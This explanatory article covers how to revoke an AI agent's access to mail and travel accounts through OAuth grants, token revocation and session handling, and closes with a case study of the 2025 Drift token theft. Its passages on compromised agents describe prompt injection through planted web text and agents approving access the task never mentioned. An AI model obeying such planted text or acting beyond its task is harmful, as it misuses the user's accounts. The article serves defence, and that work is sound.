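# Revoking an AI agent's access without locking out its human user

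## What an agent's access consists of, and what revoking it means

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in a person's online accounts, such as reading mail, filling in forms or buying tickets. Some agents work through interfaces that services provide for programs, while others operate ordinary web pages with clicks and keystrokes. Both kinds must present something that the service accepts as permission to act, and revoking an agent's access means getting the service to stop accepting it. Selective revocation, which ends one agent's access while the user and the user's other programs keep theirs, is harder. The difficulty depends mostly on whether the agent has its own credential or uses the user's.

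Suppose Ruth, a consultant, has an agent that reads her mail and books her travel. She finds that it has forwarded a client's messages to an address she doesn't recognise and moved her onto a later flight. She wants to revoke its access immediately, but she has a full day's work to do in the same mailbox and a trip in two days to manage from the same travel account. Her options depend on a choice she made when she set the agent up months ago.

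### An agent connected through OAuth

In the first set-up, Ruth connected the agent through OAuth, the standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She signs in to a server that the photo site trusts, then approves the request. The printing service gets a credential made for that one purpose instead of her password.

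Ruth's agent is in the printing service's position. In OAuth's terms it is a client, the registered program that asks for access and receives tokens. When Ruth clicked "connect", the client sent her browser to the mail service's authorization server, which records permissions and issues tokens. She signed in there and saw a list of what the client wanted. The named permissions that a token carries, such as reading a calendar, are its scope. An app with permission for Google Calendar alone cannot reach the user's photos or contacts, Google explains, though an app with permission to manage data can also edit and delete it. Ruth agreed, and the authorization server recorded that this user had given this client these permissions. That record is the grant. (Hardt's own term, "authorization grant", is narrower and means the credential that a client trades for its first token.)

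The grant can produce two kinds of token. The agent sends an access token, usually short-lived, with each request for mail. When that token expires, the agent sends a longer-lived refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token back. Ruth takes no part in these renewals. The travel site has its own authorization server and its own grant, so the agent holds two sets of tokens and Ruth has to revoke access in two places on Tuesday.

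If Ruth's mail is with Google, she first opens the page of linked apps in her account, chooses "Access to your Google Account", picks the agent, and selects "Remove access". Google lists three types of link on that page, and one app can have several of them: the app's access to the Google account, Google's access to the user's account at the app, and "Sign in with Google", which only signs the user in to the app. According to Google's description, deleting either of the last two doesn't remove the agent's access to her mail.

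### An agent in the user's own browser

In the second set-up, the agent is an extension in the browser where Ruth is already signed in. The web's basic protocol treats each request as a separate event, so a service needs a way to link the requests for messages 39 and 40 to the same browser. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) specifies the usual tool, the cookie, which is a small piece of data that a server gives to a browser and the browser returns later. When Ruth signs in, the mail service opens a session, its record that a particular browser or app is signed in as Ruth. Her browser then sends a secret, the session cookie, with each request to show that the request belongs to that session.

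A session identifies a piece of software. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, describes a session as a connection between a service and the software the user is running, based on a shared secret. The session cookie carries no information about who is operating that software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells users of its Chrome extension that Claude shares the browser's login state and can reach any site they are already signed into. OpenAI described the same access as a risk in its Atlas browser, warning that attackers who got past the safeguards could "take actions as you on logged in sites" (quoted in Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser*, 2025). OpenAI has since retired Atlas, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* notice.

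The agent's clicks may even keep the session open. NIST's guidelines require services to end a session after a period without activity, in case the user has walked away, and to restart the timer whenever there is activity. A service that follows both rules but cannot distinguish the agent from Ruth will restart the timer when the agent clicks. OAuth tokens expire separately from the session. NIST warns that they could stay valid long after the user's session has ended, so if Ruth had connected the agent through OAuth, signing out of her mail would not by itself end its access.

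Browser agents differ in how much they inherit. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, sort them by where the browser runs:

- An extension works inside the user's own browser, with its active sessions.
- A local agent can open a fresh browser on the user's machine. It starts with no logins, but the user can sign in by hand or supply a password with the task.
- A remote agent works in an isolated browser on someone else's server. It starts with no logins either, though some products let the user sign in there and keep that login for the next task.

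The remote browser at least has its own session, so the mail service could end it without ending the one on Ruth's laptop. The service still records both sessions as Ruth's.

If Ruth typed her password into the agent's settings, the agent can also open a new session whenever it needs one, unless the service asks for further proof of identity. Google warns that an app with the account password has full access to the account. OAuth was designed in response to this arrangement, and Hardt lists the problems with sharing passwords. One is that a user who has shared a password with several programs can't revoke access for just one of them, because changing the password cuts them all off.

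### Withdrawing only what the service can tell apart

A service can revoke an agent's access separately only if it can distinguish the agent's access from the user's. When the agent presents its own token, the mail service can trace the request to one client and one grant, and cancel those. If the agent instead presents Ruth's session cookie, the two share a single session, and ending it signs them both out. Ruth can sign in again, but if the agent is still running in that browser, it regains access too because it shares her new login.

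*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, calls the two arrangements delegation and impersonation. Under delegation the credential identifies both the user and the agent, while under impersonation outside services receive only the user's identity. South judges that telling a screen-operating agent's actions from its user's is "nearly impossible". That seems right for a service that has only the session to go by, though it applies to the tools of 2025, and the white paper points to early work on ways for such agents to identify themselves.

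Many organisations fall between these cases because their agents share API keys (long-lived secrets for programs). *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, while 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. The figures are second-hand and a poor guide to private users like Ruth. A company that cancels a shared key leaves its staff signed in but stops every agent that used it, including those that were working properly.

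### Three acts that people confuse

"Turning the agent off" can mean three things. Ruth can stop the agent's process by ending the task or quitting the program. She can close her account with the agent's operator, the company that provides it. Or she can withdraw the agent's access at the mail service and the travel site. Different parties can take each of these steps.

| Act | User | Employer | Agent's operator | Service the agent uses |
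|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | Yes | Yes, on devices or plans it manages | Yes, if the agent runs on its servers | No |
| Close the account with the operator | Yes | Yes, for a company plan | Yes | No |
| Withdraw access at the service | Yes, where the settings allow it | Yes, for accounts it administers | Partly: it can give up tokens it holds | Yes |

Stopping the process is the fastest option and the right first move. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells users to stop the task immediately if Claude starts visiting unexpected sites or asking for sensitive information. An employer on a team plan can also disable the extension for the whole organisation or restrict it to approved sites. But the grant, the tokens and the session all remain after the process stops, so anyone who restarts the agent gives it back the access it had before.

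Closing the account with the operator ends a contract and perhaps a subscription, but it may not end the agent's access to the user's mail. The grant is a record at the mail service, which may not be notified of the closure, and a careless operator might keep its tokens. Similarly, deleting a link may not delete the data the app has already received. According to Google's *Learn about linked apps*, the user has to go to the app's own website to have that data deleted.

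A credential becomes useless to everyone who has a copy only when it is withdrawn at the service. South adds a step, de-provisioning, which removes the agent's identity along with its permissions. If the owner revokes only the agent's current credentials, the agent may still have a registration and trusted connections that somebody could revive. In a company, the central identity system should delete the agent and notify every connected service. On a consumer platform, the user has to start the process, for instance by deleting a custom agent.

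### Four questions about any revocation

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on what account holders should be able to delegate to agents, argues that users should be able to end an agent's authority without ending their own relationship with the service. It also argues that revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated actions, and trigger any duty to delete data. These requirements give four questions for testing an actual revocation.

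1. **Does the human keep access?** Ruth needs her mailbox on Tuesday afternoon. A measure that locks her out for a day may still be worth taking, but it isn't selective.
2. **How soon does the cut take effect?** The settings page may confirm the removal at once while an access token already in the agent's hands works until it expires. Whether it does depends on how the service checks tokens.
3. **Does it cover every route the agent has?** Ruth's agent has a grant for mail and another for travel, and she may have forgotten that she once gave it a password as well. It may also have opened new routes. In the experiments of *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text on a web page led agents with a signed-in session to approve access that the user's task had never mentioned.
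4. **What must someone repair afterwards?** Revocation does not bring back the forwarded messages or the original flight. Ruth has to tell her client, rebook, and ask the operator to delete its copies of her mail.

Residual access is whatever the agent, or anyone holding its credentials, can still do after revocation. The second and third questions are ways to look for it.

### Compromised and misbehaving agents

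Ruth doesn't yet know why her agent forwarded those messages, and the cause affects which of the three acts will help.

The agent may be compromised in one of two ways. The first is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a web page or an email, and the agent reads them as part of its task and follows them with whatever access it has. Shapira and colleagues built injections that did not look like commands, such as a fake system note recommending a different website "for a more complete analysis". In their tests of four agents in 2025, such attacks succeeded 80 to 100% of the time, depending on the payload, and the attacker needed only the ability to post on a public site. Defences have improved since. Anthropic now reports a success rate below 0.08% for its Chrome extension, although that is the company's own test, built from attack techniques already known to work.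 Stopping the process interrupts this kind of attack, because the attacker can act only through the agent. However, the planted text is still in the inbox, and the agent may read it again if Ruth restarts it.

In the second way, somebody has copied the agent's credentials. Otsuka and colleagues point out that this requires no change to the underlying model, so the agent may go on behaving perfectly well while a stranger uses its tokens from another machine. Stopping the process now achieves nothing. Ruth has to withdraw access at the service. If the stranger has copied her session cookie, the credential to cancel is her own, and an ordinary cookie works for whoever presents it. (NIST mentions newer schemes that tie a session to one device, under which a copied secret is not enough.)

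A misbehaving agent acts wrongly without an outsider controlling it. Perhaps Ruth asked it to keep a colleague informed and it picked the wrong address. Stopping it ends the immediate harm, and she may not want to remove it altogether. With OAuth, if the mail service offers the choice, she could reconnect it with a smaller scope that lets it read mail but not send it. The browser set-up has no scopes at the mail service to reduce. Her main protection there is to run the agent from the start in a separate browser profile that is not signed in to sensitive accounts, as Anthropic recommends.

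Ruth cannot tell from her sent-mail folder whether the agent misread her, followed a planted instruction, or had nothing to do with the forwarded message, because the message looks the same in each case. The service's records may not help either, since, as South notes, services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's. In the browser set-up, the log will probably show Ruth forwarding her own mail. Until she knows more, the safe assumption is that someone has copied the credentials, in which case stopping the agent is not enough.

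## Revoking one agent's OAuth grant

Ruth's OAuth set-up is the one where selective revocation should work, because her agent has its own tokens and the mail service can cancel them without affecting her session. How much the service actually cancels, and how soon, depends on choices that the OAuth standards leave to each service.

### From consent to refusal

The agent's access begins and ends in five steps.

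1. The client sends Ruth's browser to the authorization server with its client identifier, the scopes it wants and a return address. Once she agrees, the server sends the browser back with a short-lived code.
2. The client trades the code for an access token and a refresh token.
3. The agent calls the server that holds Ruth's mail and puts the access token in the request. In OAuth's terms this is a resource server, and it may be a different machine from the authorization server.
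4. Somebody revokes the access.
5. On the agent's next call, the resource server refuses the access token. The client tries its refresh token, the authorization server refuses that too, and the client has to ask Ruth for consent again.

Step 4 can happen in two ways. Ruth can select "Remove access" on the mail service's own web page, and the service decides how to carry out the removal. Alternatively, the client, which in Ruth's case means the agent's operator, can send the authorization server a message specified in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013). The message contains the token to cancel, an optional hint about its type, and the client's own credentials. The server checks the credentials and confirms that it issued the token to this client, then invalidates the token immediately. In practice, the paper acknowledges, the change may reach some of a service's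 machines later than others.

The message was designed mainly for cleanup. A client can cancel its tokens when the user logs out or uninstalls the app, so that no forgotten grant stays valid without the user's knowledge. It isn't offered as a general defence against token theft, but an operator that discovers a theft can still use it to cancel the stolen tokens. If the operator itself is the problem, Ruth has to rely on the mail service's page.

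The server returns the same success code whether it cancelled a working token or received one that was already invalid, because either way the token is now invalid, as the client wanted. An operator that submits last month's refresh token by mistake therefore gets a success code, while this month's token may still work.

### What a service must cancel

Internet standards use capitalised words to show how strict a rule is. MUST means every service has to follow the rule, SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, and MAY makes it optional. Lodderstedt and colleagues set rules of different strictness for the two kinds of token.

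| Token the client asks to revoke | Required | Recommended | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | End that refresh token | End all access tokens from the same grant, if the service can revoke access tokens at all | End the grant itself |
| Access token | Nothing, since a service may lack this function | Offer the function and end that token | End the refresh token and the grant too |

If an operator revokes only the access token and the service leaves the refresh token valid, the client can use the refresh token to get a new access token within a second. Revoking the refresh token stops these renewals, but the agent's current access token may keep working until it expires.

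Some services do not let clients revoke access tokens. Resend's *Revoke Token*, the documentation of an email service for developers, says that a revocation request marked as being for an access token will fail. *Token Revocation*, from the cloud printing service ezeep, says that access tokens cannot be revoked and expire within an hour. ezeep forbids the client to use the access token in the meantime. An honest client will comply, but someone who has copied the token can keep using it for up to an hour.

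Both services comply with the standard. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) rates the revocability of OAuth tokens as "deployment-dependent". That is better than its rating for static API keys, which owners revoke by hand and irregularly. But because revocation depends on the deployment, Ruth can't tell what will happen when she removes the agent just from knowing that a service uses OAuth.

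### Token, grant, client or everything

Ruth wants to end one agent's access to one account, but an administrator may want to end much more during an incident. Services offer revocation at several levels, and the broader levels also stop agents that were working properly.

| Target | Who loses access | What stays | How access returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One access token | Whoever holds that token | The agent's access, if its refresh token survives | The client renews it without the user |
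| One user's grant to one client | That user's agent | The user's session, other clients, other users of this client | The user approves the client again |
| All refresh tokens of one client | Every user's agent under that client | The registration, and access tokens until they expire | Each user signs in through the client again |
| The client itself | Every user's agent under that client | Users' own sessions and other clients | Users move to another client |
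| All OAuth access in an organisation | Nearly every connected program | Browser sessions and other kinds of credential | Each user approves each program again |

Elastic, a search software company, lets administrators revoke either a single grant or a whole client. Outside AI applications can use the tools in its Agent Builder through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. In Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, a "connection" is one user's authorised session for one client. Revoking a connection leaves the client registered, so colleagues who use the same client are unaffected, and the user can reconnect by going through the approval again. Revoking the client ends all of its connections, and the people affected need a different client before they can connect again. Before revoking a client, the administrator is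 shown how many active connections will end and must type the client's name.

Revoking a connection ends the current permission without banning the agent. If Ruth removes an agent and approves it again out of habit the next day, it regains access. Revoking the client is a stronger block if the same program can't register again under a new identifier. South notes that MCP's original approach let any client register itself, with no link to an accountable developer. On such a server, a program whose registration was revoked could create another, although it would still need a user's approval.

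Elastic's documentation also warns that removing someone from a company's identity provider, the central system for staff accounts, does not automatically revoke that person's connections, so an administrator has to revoke them by hand when an employee leaves. Otherwise, an agent the employee connected could keep its access after the employee's own account is removed.

Elastic separates deletion from revocation. It allows deletion only of connections and clients that someone has already revoked, and a revoked connection otherwise stays visible for 90 days. Surapani and colleagues recommend a similar separation, giving an agent's identity four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that nobody confuses revocation with deletion and the audit records survive. An administrator who deletes everything may lose the evidence of which agent had access to what.

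Redpanda's *rpk ai oauth-client revoke-tokens* documents a command that falls between Elastic's two levels. It cancels every refresh token that the data company's AI gateway has issued for one named client, so all of that client's users have to sign in again. Access tokens already issued may keep working, typically for minutes. The command would suit an operator whose agent is leaking data for every customer. It is too broad for Ruth's problem because it also cuts off users whose agents are not causing harm.

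Buildkite, a service for building and testing software, offers the widest control. Its *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes how administrators can revoke all OAuth access and refresh tokens across the organisation during a suspected security incident, without contacting support. Revocation runs in the background and includes the administrator's own OAuth access, as well as connections made through Buildkite's command-line tool and remote MCP. Browser sessions stay open, so staff can keep working in the web interface, but users have to authorise each affected integration again.

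That separates people from programs quite well, but not one program from another. Personal API tokens keep working, as do OAuth tokens that Buildkite issued without a refresh token and authorisations that users make after the administrator confirms the revocation. An AI agent that uses a colleague's personal API token or signed-in browser is unaffected.

The larger identity platforms, which handle sign-in for thousands of other applications, are harder to judge. Google lets a user like Ruth remove one app from her account. At Microsoft, however, nobody could revoke refresh tokens for a specific application, and revoking OAuth permissions would affect other applications too, according to an undated answer to an administrator on Microsoft's support forum. The suggested workaround was to make users sign in again at a fixed interval, such as every 30 minutes, which limits an agent's access but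 interrupts people all day.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has since closed this gap, but it has acted on a related problem. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August 2026 post in Microsoft's technical community about "instant revocation" of tokens for service principals, the identities that applications have in a customer's directory. Such revocation stops an application's own tokens across a company rather than ending one user's grant to it. An administrator who needs to end a single user's grant should test that control with a spare account before an incident, on any platform.

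### When an agent trades its token for another

The server that an agent calls often has to call a second server. If Ruth's agent asks for a summary of her trip, the first server may have to fetch entries from her calendar, and it needs a token that the calendar will accept. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a protocol for getting one. A program gives the authorization server one token and receives another, perhaps with fewer scopes or for a different service.

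The request always includes a subject token, which represents the person the program is acting for. If the request includes only that token, the result is impersonation, and the new token looks like Ruth's. Its rights may be limited in scope and duration, so impersonation doesn't necessarily let the agent do everything Ruth can.

For delegation, the program adds an actor token, which represents the party that will do the acting. The authorization server can then issue a token that identifies both. Decoded, such a token might look like this, with invented names and values:

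```json
{
  "iss": "mail-login",
  "aud": "calendar",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1791284400,
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-7" }
}
```

The first two lines identify the issuer and the service that should accept the token. "sub" is the subject, Ruth, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 11:00 UTC on Tuesday 6 October 2026. The "act" claim on the last line identifies the agent acting for her, and without it this would be an impersonation token.

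The "act" claim is useful when several agents share one client registration. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal by one author, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications supply the claim but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. The working copy separates three identities that a service might otherwise confuse: the registered client, the person who gave permission, and the actor using that permission. Suppose an operator runs a travel agent and a mail agent under one registration. The calendar could not distinguish them by client identifier alone, but with the "act" claim it could refuse "travel-agent-7" and continue to serve the mail agent and Ruth.

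The calendar could refuse calls from "travel-agent-7" only if somebody gave it a rule to do so. The "act" claim is a label inside a token, and adding it doesn't cancel the token or notify the calendar that Ruth has changed her mind. The calendar needs a record that the agent is banned and has to check for the agent's name on each call. Jones and colleagues define the claim and tell services to take the current actor into account in access decisions, but they don't define a list of banned actors or a way to distribute one.

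Token exchange can make revocation harder. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. They say that extending a revocation from one token to the other may be desirable but isn't a general property of the protocol. Suppose the agent trades its token at 10:08 for a calendar token that lasts an hour, and Ruth removes the agent at 10:10. Even if the mail service cancels everything it issued under her grant, the calendar token may still work until 11:08. In a chain of agents, the same gap can occur at each exchange.

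### What narrower scopes do

Ruth might consider reducing the agent's scopes instead of removing the agent. If it had never had permission to send mail, it could not have forwarded her client's messages. Narrow scopes limit the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a problem and in the minutes between a revocation and its effect.

Scopes don't revoke access an agent already has. An access token that carries its own list of scopes keeps that list until it expires, so issuing a narrower token at 10:10 leaves the wider one from 10:00 in force. Ruth would have to revoke the old tokens and then reconnect the agent with fewer permissions. Scopes also don't identify the agent. Two agents that may both read her calendar carry the same scope, so withdrawing "calendar.read" from everyone would stop both.

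OAuth scopes are also coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for sending email doesn't specify the task or the recipient, and a scope for reading files doesn't specify which documents the task needs or when the permission should expire. Ruth's agent may have had every permission it needed to send that message to the wrong address. Newer OAuth extensions help by carrying structured details about a particular transaction, but someone still has to translate an instruction like "keep my colleague informed" into terms a server can check.

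Requesting one token for several services can widen access further. In token exchange, Jones and colleagues explain, such a request covers every scope at every service. If an agent requests "read" and "send" for both a personal and a work mailbox, the request includes sending from the work mailbox, even if the agent only needs to read there. Separate tokens for each mailbox avoid this and are easier to revoke individually.

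### Why a revoked token may still work

A resource server can check an access token in two basic ways, depending on the type of token. A self-contained token includes everything the server needs to make its decision, typically with a signature that proves who issued it. The server verifies the signature, reads the scopes and expiry time, and answers the agent without contacting another server. This is fast, but revocation doesn't change the token, so the server will accept it until it expires. The other type of token works as a reference number that the resource server must look up with the authorization server, which rejects the lookup if the token has been revoked.

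*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardises how a resource server checks a token with the authorization server. The resource server sends the token and receives a short record, which must state whether the token is active and may add its scopes, client and user. For a revoked token, the record is just "active": false. Richer advises against including the reason, to disclose as little as possible. The method also works for self-contained tokens, provided that the resource server sends them to be checked.

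Checking a token with the authorization server on every call adds traffic, so Richer lets resource servers cache the answer for a while. He warns that a revoked token can still work during that time. Very sensitive services can turn off caching and accept the extra traffic.

The size of the difference is easy to work out. Suppose (all these numbers are invented) that the agent receives a 60-minute access token at 10:00 and makes 100 calls a minute. Ruth revokes its access at 10:10, and the authorization server cancels the refresh token too, so no new access token will follow. If *r* is the number of calls per minute, *L* the minutes left on the token, and *d* the longest delay before the resource server learns of the revocation, then

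calls after revocation ≤ *r* × min(*L*, *d*)

If the resource server never checks the token's status, the agent can keep working until the token expires, which leaves it 50 minutes and 5,000 more calls. If the server reuses each status answer for 30 seconds, the agent can make up to 50 calls after Ruth clicks, the worst case being that the server checked just before she did. If she clicks at a random point in the 30 seconds, the agent can make about 25 more calls on average.

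| Method | Most calls after revocation | Requests to the authorization server per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no check | 5,000 | 1 renewal |
| 5-minute tokens, no check | 500 | 12 renewals |
| 60-minute token, status cached for 30 seconds | 50 | 1 renewal and about 120 status checks |
| 60-minute token, status checked on every call | None, apart from calls already under way | 1 renewal and 6,000 status checks |

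The row with 5-minute tokens shows the compromise that Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest for services that don't want to check every call. In the worst case, the agent renewed its token just before the revocation. For most mailboxes the 30-second cache seems better, since it cuts the agent's remaining calls by 99% compared with no check and needs only two status requests a minute. But the number of calls is a poor measure of harm, because one call is enough to forward a contract and 50 calls could forward 50 messages.

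When prompt revocation can't be guaranteed, South suggests instead limiting the number of times the credential can be used. At this pace, a token good for 200 calls would stop Ruth's agent after two minutes, whether or not her revocation had reached any server. It would also stop an agent working properly, so somebody has to choose the number to suit the task.

### Telling the servers instead of waiting for them to ask

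Continuous access evaluation (CAE) has the authorization server report relevant changes as they happen, so the resource server doesn't have to query it about each token, as it does with introspection. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains Microsoft's version, which builds on a profile from the OpenID Foundation. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, exchanges security events directly with resource servers, so a resource server can refuse a token before it expires. Under an earlier proposal, resource servers would have regularly fetched a list of revoked tokens. According to Insinuator, that draft expired without becoming a standard.

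Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Azure DevOps, its platform for software teams, explains that without CAE the service might take up to an hour to react when a user's account is deleted, because it waits for the existing token to expire. With CAE, it reacts in near real time. However, Petri's *Understanding and Exploring Continuous Access Evaluation for Azure Active Directory*, an older article on the same feature, reports Microsoft's caution that some events could take up to 15 minutes to arrive. At 100 calls a minute, Ruth's agent could make 1,500 calls in that time.

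CAE also makes a failed revocation signal more serious, because its tokens can last much longer. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) notes that a CAE token can last up to 28 hours, compared with the usual 60 to 90 minutes, and warns that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily a good thing. Microsoft reasons that events and policy checks now end access, so token expiry matters less and applications run more steadily with fewer renewals. That holds as long as every event arrives and every server acts on it. If Ruth's agent had a 28-hour token and a server missed the revocation event at minute 10, the agent could keep using that server for another 27 hours and 50 minutes, enough for 167,000 calls at the invented rate. Nothing suggests that such failures are common.

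The events that trigger fast revocation also make it hard to target one agent. Office 365 for IT Pros gives password resets and the deletion or disabling of an account as examples, all of which affect the user. An administrator who disabled Ruth's account to cut off the agent quickly would lock Ruth out too. Microsoft's newer work on service principals applies the same speed to applications, which is closer to what Ruth needs, though an application may serve many users at once.

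### Conditions for cutting off one agent

Ruth's agent needs a grant that no other agent uses. A grant joins one user to one client, so if an operator runs five agents under a single client, Ruth may see only one entry in her settings and have to remove all five. It is worse if an agent signs in under another program's client identity, because the service will treat it as that program. Separate clients are the simplest remedy. An "act" claim can also distinguish the agents where the service checks it, but that requires more of every server involved. Otsuka and colleagues found that many organisations still run agents on shared keys.

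The service must also be able to revoke access at the right level, which for Ruth is her own grant to one client, including the refresh token. If the service offers only a password reset, a sign-out everywhere or an organisation-wide cut, she will lose something else along with the agent. If it cancels the access token but leaves the refresh token, the agent can use the refresh token to get a new access token.

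Finally, every resource server that accepts the agent's tokens has to enforce the revocation, including servers that received their tokens through an exchange. Ruth can't confirm this from her settings page, which may show the agent as removed at 10:10 while a server still accepts its token until 11:00. A log entry showing that the resource server refused a call from the agent is better evidence. Until she has such an entry from each service, or the longest-lived token has expired, she should assume the agent can still read her mail.

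## The stolen Drift tokens of August 2025

Ruth wants to cancel one grant, but in August 2025 the sales software company Salesloft had to cancel a whole product's access to its customers' accounts on Salesforce, where many businesses keep their sales and support data. An intruder had stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product, and used them to copy records from those accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token Drift held for Salesforce, and employees could still use Salesforce with their own logins. But the intruder already had the data, and the revocation did not cover Drift's credentials for other services.

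One or more people, not an AI agent acting on its own, carried out the thefts using an integration's tokens. The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent", which describes the product fairly but could suggest that the agent itself was the thief. The investigators reported no misbehaviour by Drift's chatbot. The case is relevant because Drift held the same kind of delegated credential as Ruth's agent.

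### What Drift could reach

Drift answers questions from visitors to a company's website and estimates how likely they are to buy, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It can send the information it collects to Salesforce. An administrator at the company connected the two through OAuth, which gave Drift access and refresh tokens for the company's Salesforce data.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact the company. But the credential Drift held could export the text of Cloudflare's support cases in bulk, which seems far more access than that job needed.

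Customers could connect Drift to other services too. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the intruder had stolen tokens for hundreds of them, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Some connections used API keys instead of OAuth, and Salesloft could not cancel those keys itself.

### How the intruder got the tokens

Early accounts differed. The Hacker News (2025) described a breach of Salesloft's platform, while Krebs on Security wrote on 1 September that the method was still unclear. The best available answer comes from Mandiant, the Google-owned investigation firm that Salesloft hired. Its findings as of 6 September 2025, which appear in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, give this sequence:

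1. Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing code. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows.
2. During the same months, they explored the Salesloft and Drift systems.
3. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.
4. They used those tokens to read customers' data.

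According to Mandiant's final summary, accurate as of 30 September, the whole intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September, and the intruder took secrets stored in environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs. Such secrets often include cloud credentials, so they may explain the third step, but Salesloft has not confirmed this. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

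### What the intruder copied

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's advisory on the campaign, dates the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder queried customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, exported large volumes of data, and then searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports about 760 Salesforce instances and 1.5 billion records, but Google's advisory gives no record count to compare with the second figure.

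Cloudflare published the most detailed record of the attack on a single customer. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce data at 22:14 UTC on 12 August. Over the next two days they listed the types of record, counted accounts and users, studied how support staff handled cases, and looked up the limits on automated requests. After nearly 48 hours away, they returned on 16 August to count the cases. On 17 August they switched to a different server and exported the case text in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. They deleted the export job 24 seconds later to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

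Even a revocation that took effect within seconds would have had to come before those three minutes. The better time to revoke Drift's credential was during the four and a half days of exploration, when an unfamiliar address was using it to run queries that a chatbot had little reason to make.

### Employees kept their own logins

There is good, though indirect, evidence that employees kept their access to Salesforce. Drift had its own identity there. Cloudflare disabled a separate "Drift user account", and Larsen and colleagues told customers to check the activity of the "Drift connection user". Cancelling Drift's tokens therefore didn't require ending any employee's session.

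Salesloft's notices from the following week also indicate that employees could still open Salesforce after it had disconnected all of Salesloft's products. Salesloft told customers that both systems continued to run independently, and its list of unaffected features included sending emails from its browser extension while viewing a record in Salesforce.

Some employees did have to change their passwords. Larsen and colleagues recommended resetting the passwords of associated user accounts and limiting how long Salesforce sessions could last. These measures would have interrupted people briefly, which is different from locking them out to stop the intruder.

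### Twelve days before the first revocation

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. That was 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last theft for which Larsen and colleagues give a date. At Cloudflare, the intruder had a working credential for more than a week before the revocation, which came three days after the export. The revocation prevented further access with the same tokens, but there is no evidence that it interrupted a theft in progress.

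Customers learned what had happened even later. On 20 August, Salesloft notified them of a security issue and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security noted, didn't say that anyone had stolen the tokens. Cloudflare had no reason to connect the notice with its own data until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August. During those three days, the intruder had the support cases, and Cloudflare didn't know to search them for secrets.

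The request to reconnect was also risky. Customers who reconnected on 20 August gave Drift new tokens just after someone had stolen the old ones from it. Salesloft did not bring in Mandiant until the following week, and Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion continues until 5 September. Mandiant did not report that the intruder stole any of the new tokens, and Salesloft said it saw no continuing malicious activity. Still, it would have been safer to leave Drift disconnected until investigators had checked it.

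### Drift's other connections needed separate revocations

Salesloft at first said that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google found that this was wrong. The intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, an integration with customers' mail, and on 9 August had used them to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace 19 days after the intruder used the tokens. Elastic, whose Salesforce data the intruder had not touched, found that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts.

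The tokens limited the damage in one respect, since the intruder could reach only the Workspace accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company.

It took several organisations more than two weeks to cut off the remaining access:

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut off | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Every Drift token for Salesforce | Drift's credentials for other services, and the option to reconnect |
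| 27–28 August | Salesforce | Drift's connections to Salesforce and to its Slack and Pardot products | Drift's credentials for services outside Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google | Drift Email's tokens and Drift's connection to Workspace | API keys and tokens for other services |
| 28 August | Salesforce | The connections of all other Salesloft products | Salesforce and Salesloft as separate systems |
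| Late August onwards | Each customer | The API keys it had given to Drift | Any key that the customer missed |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Drift itself | Customers' API keys, until they revoked them |

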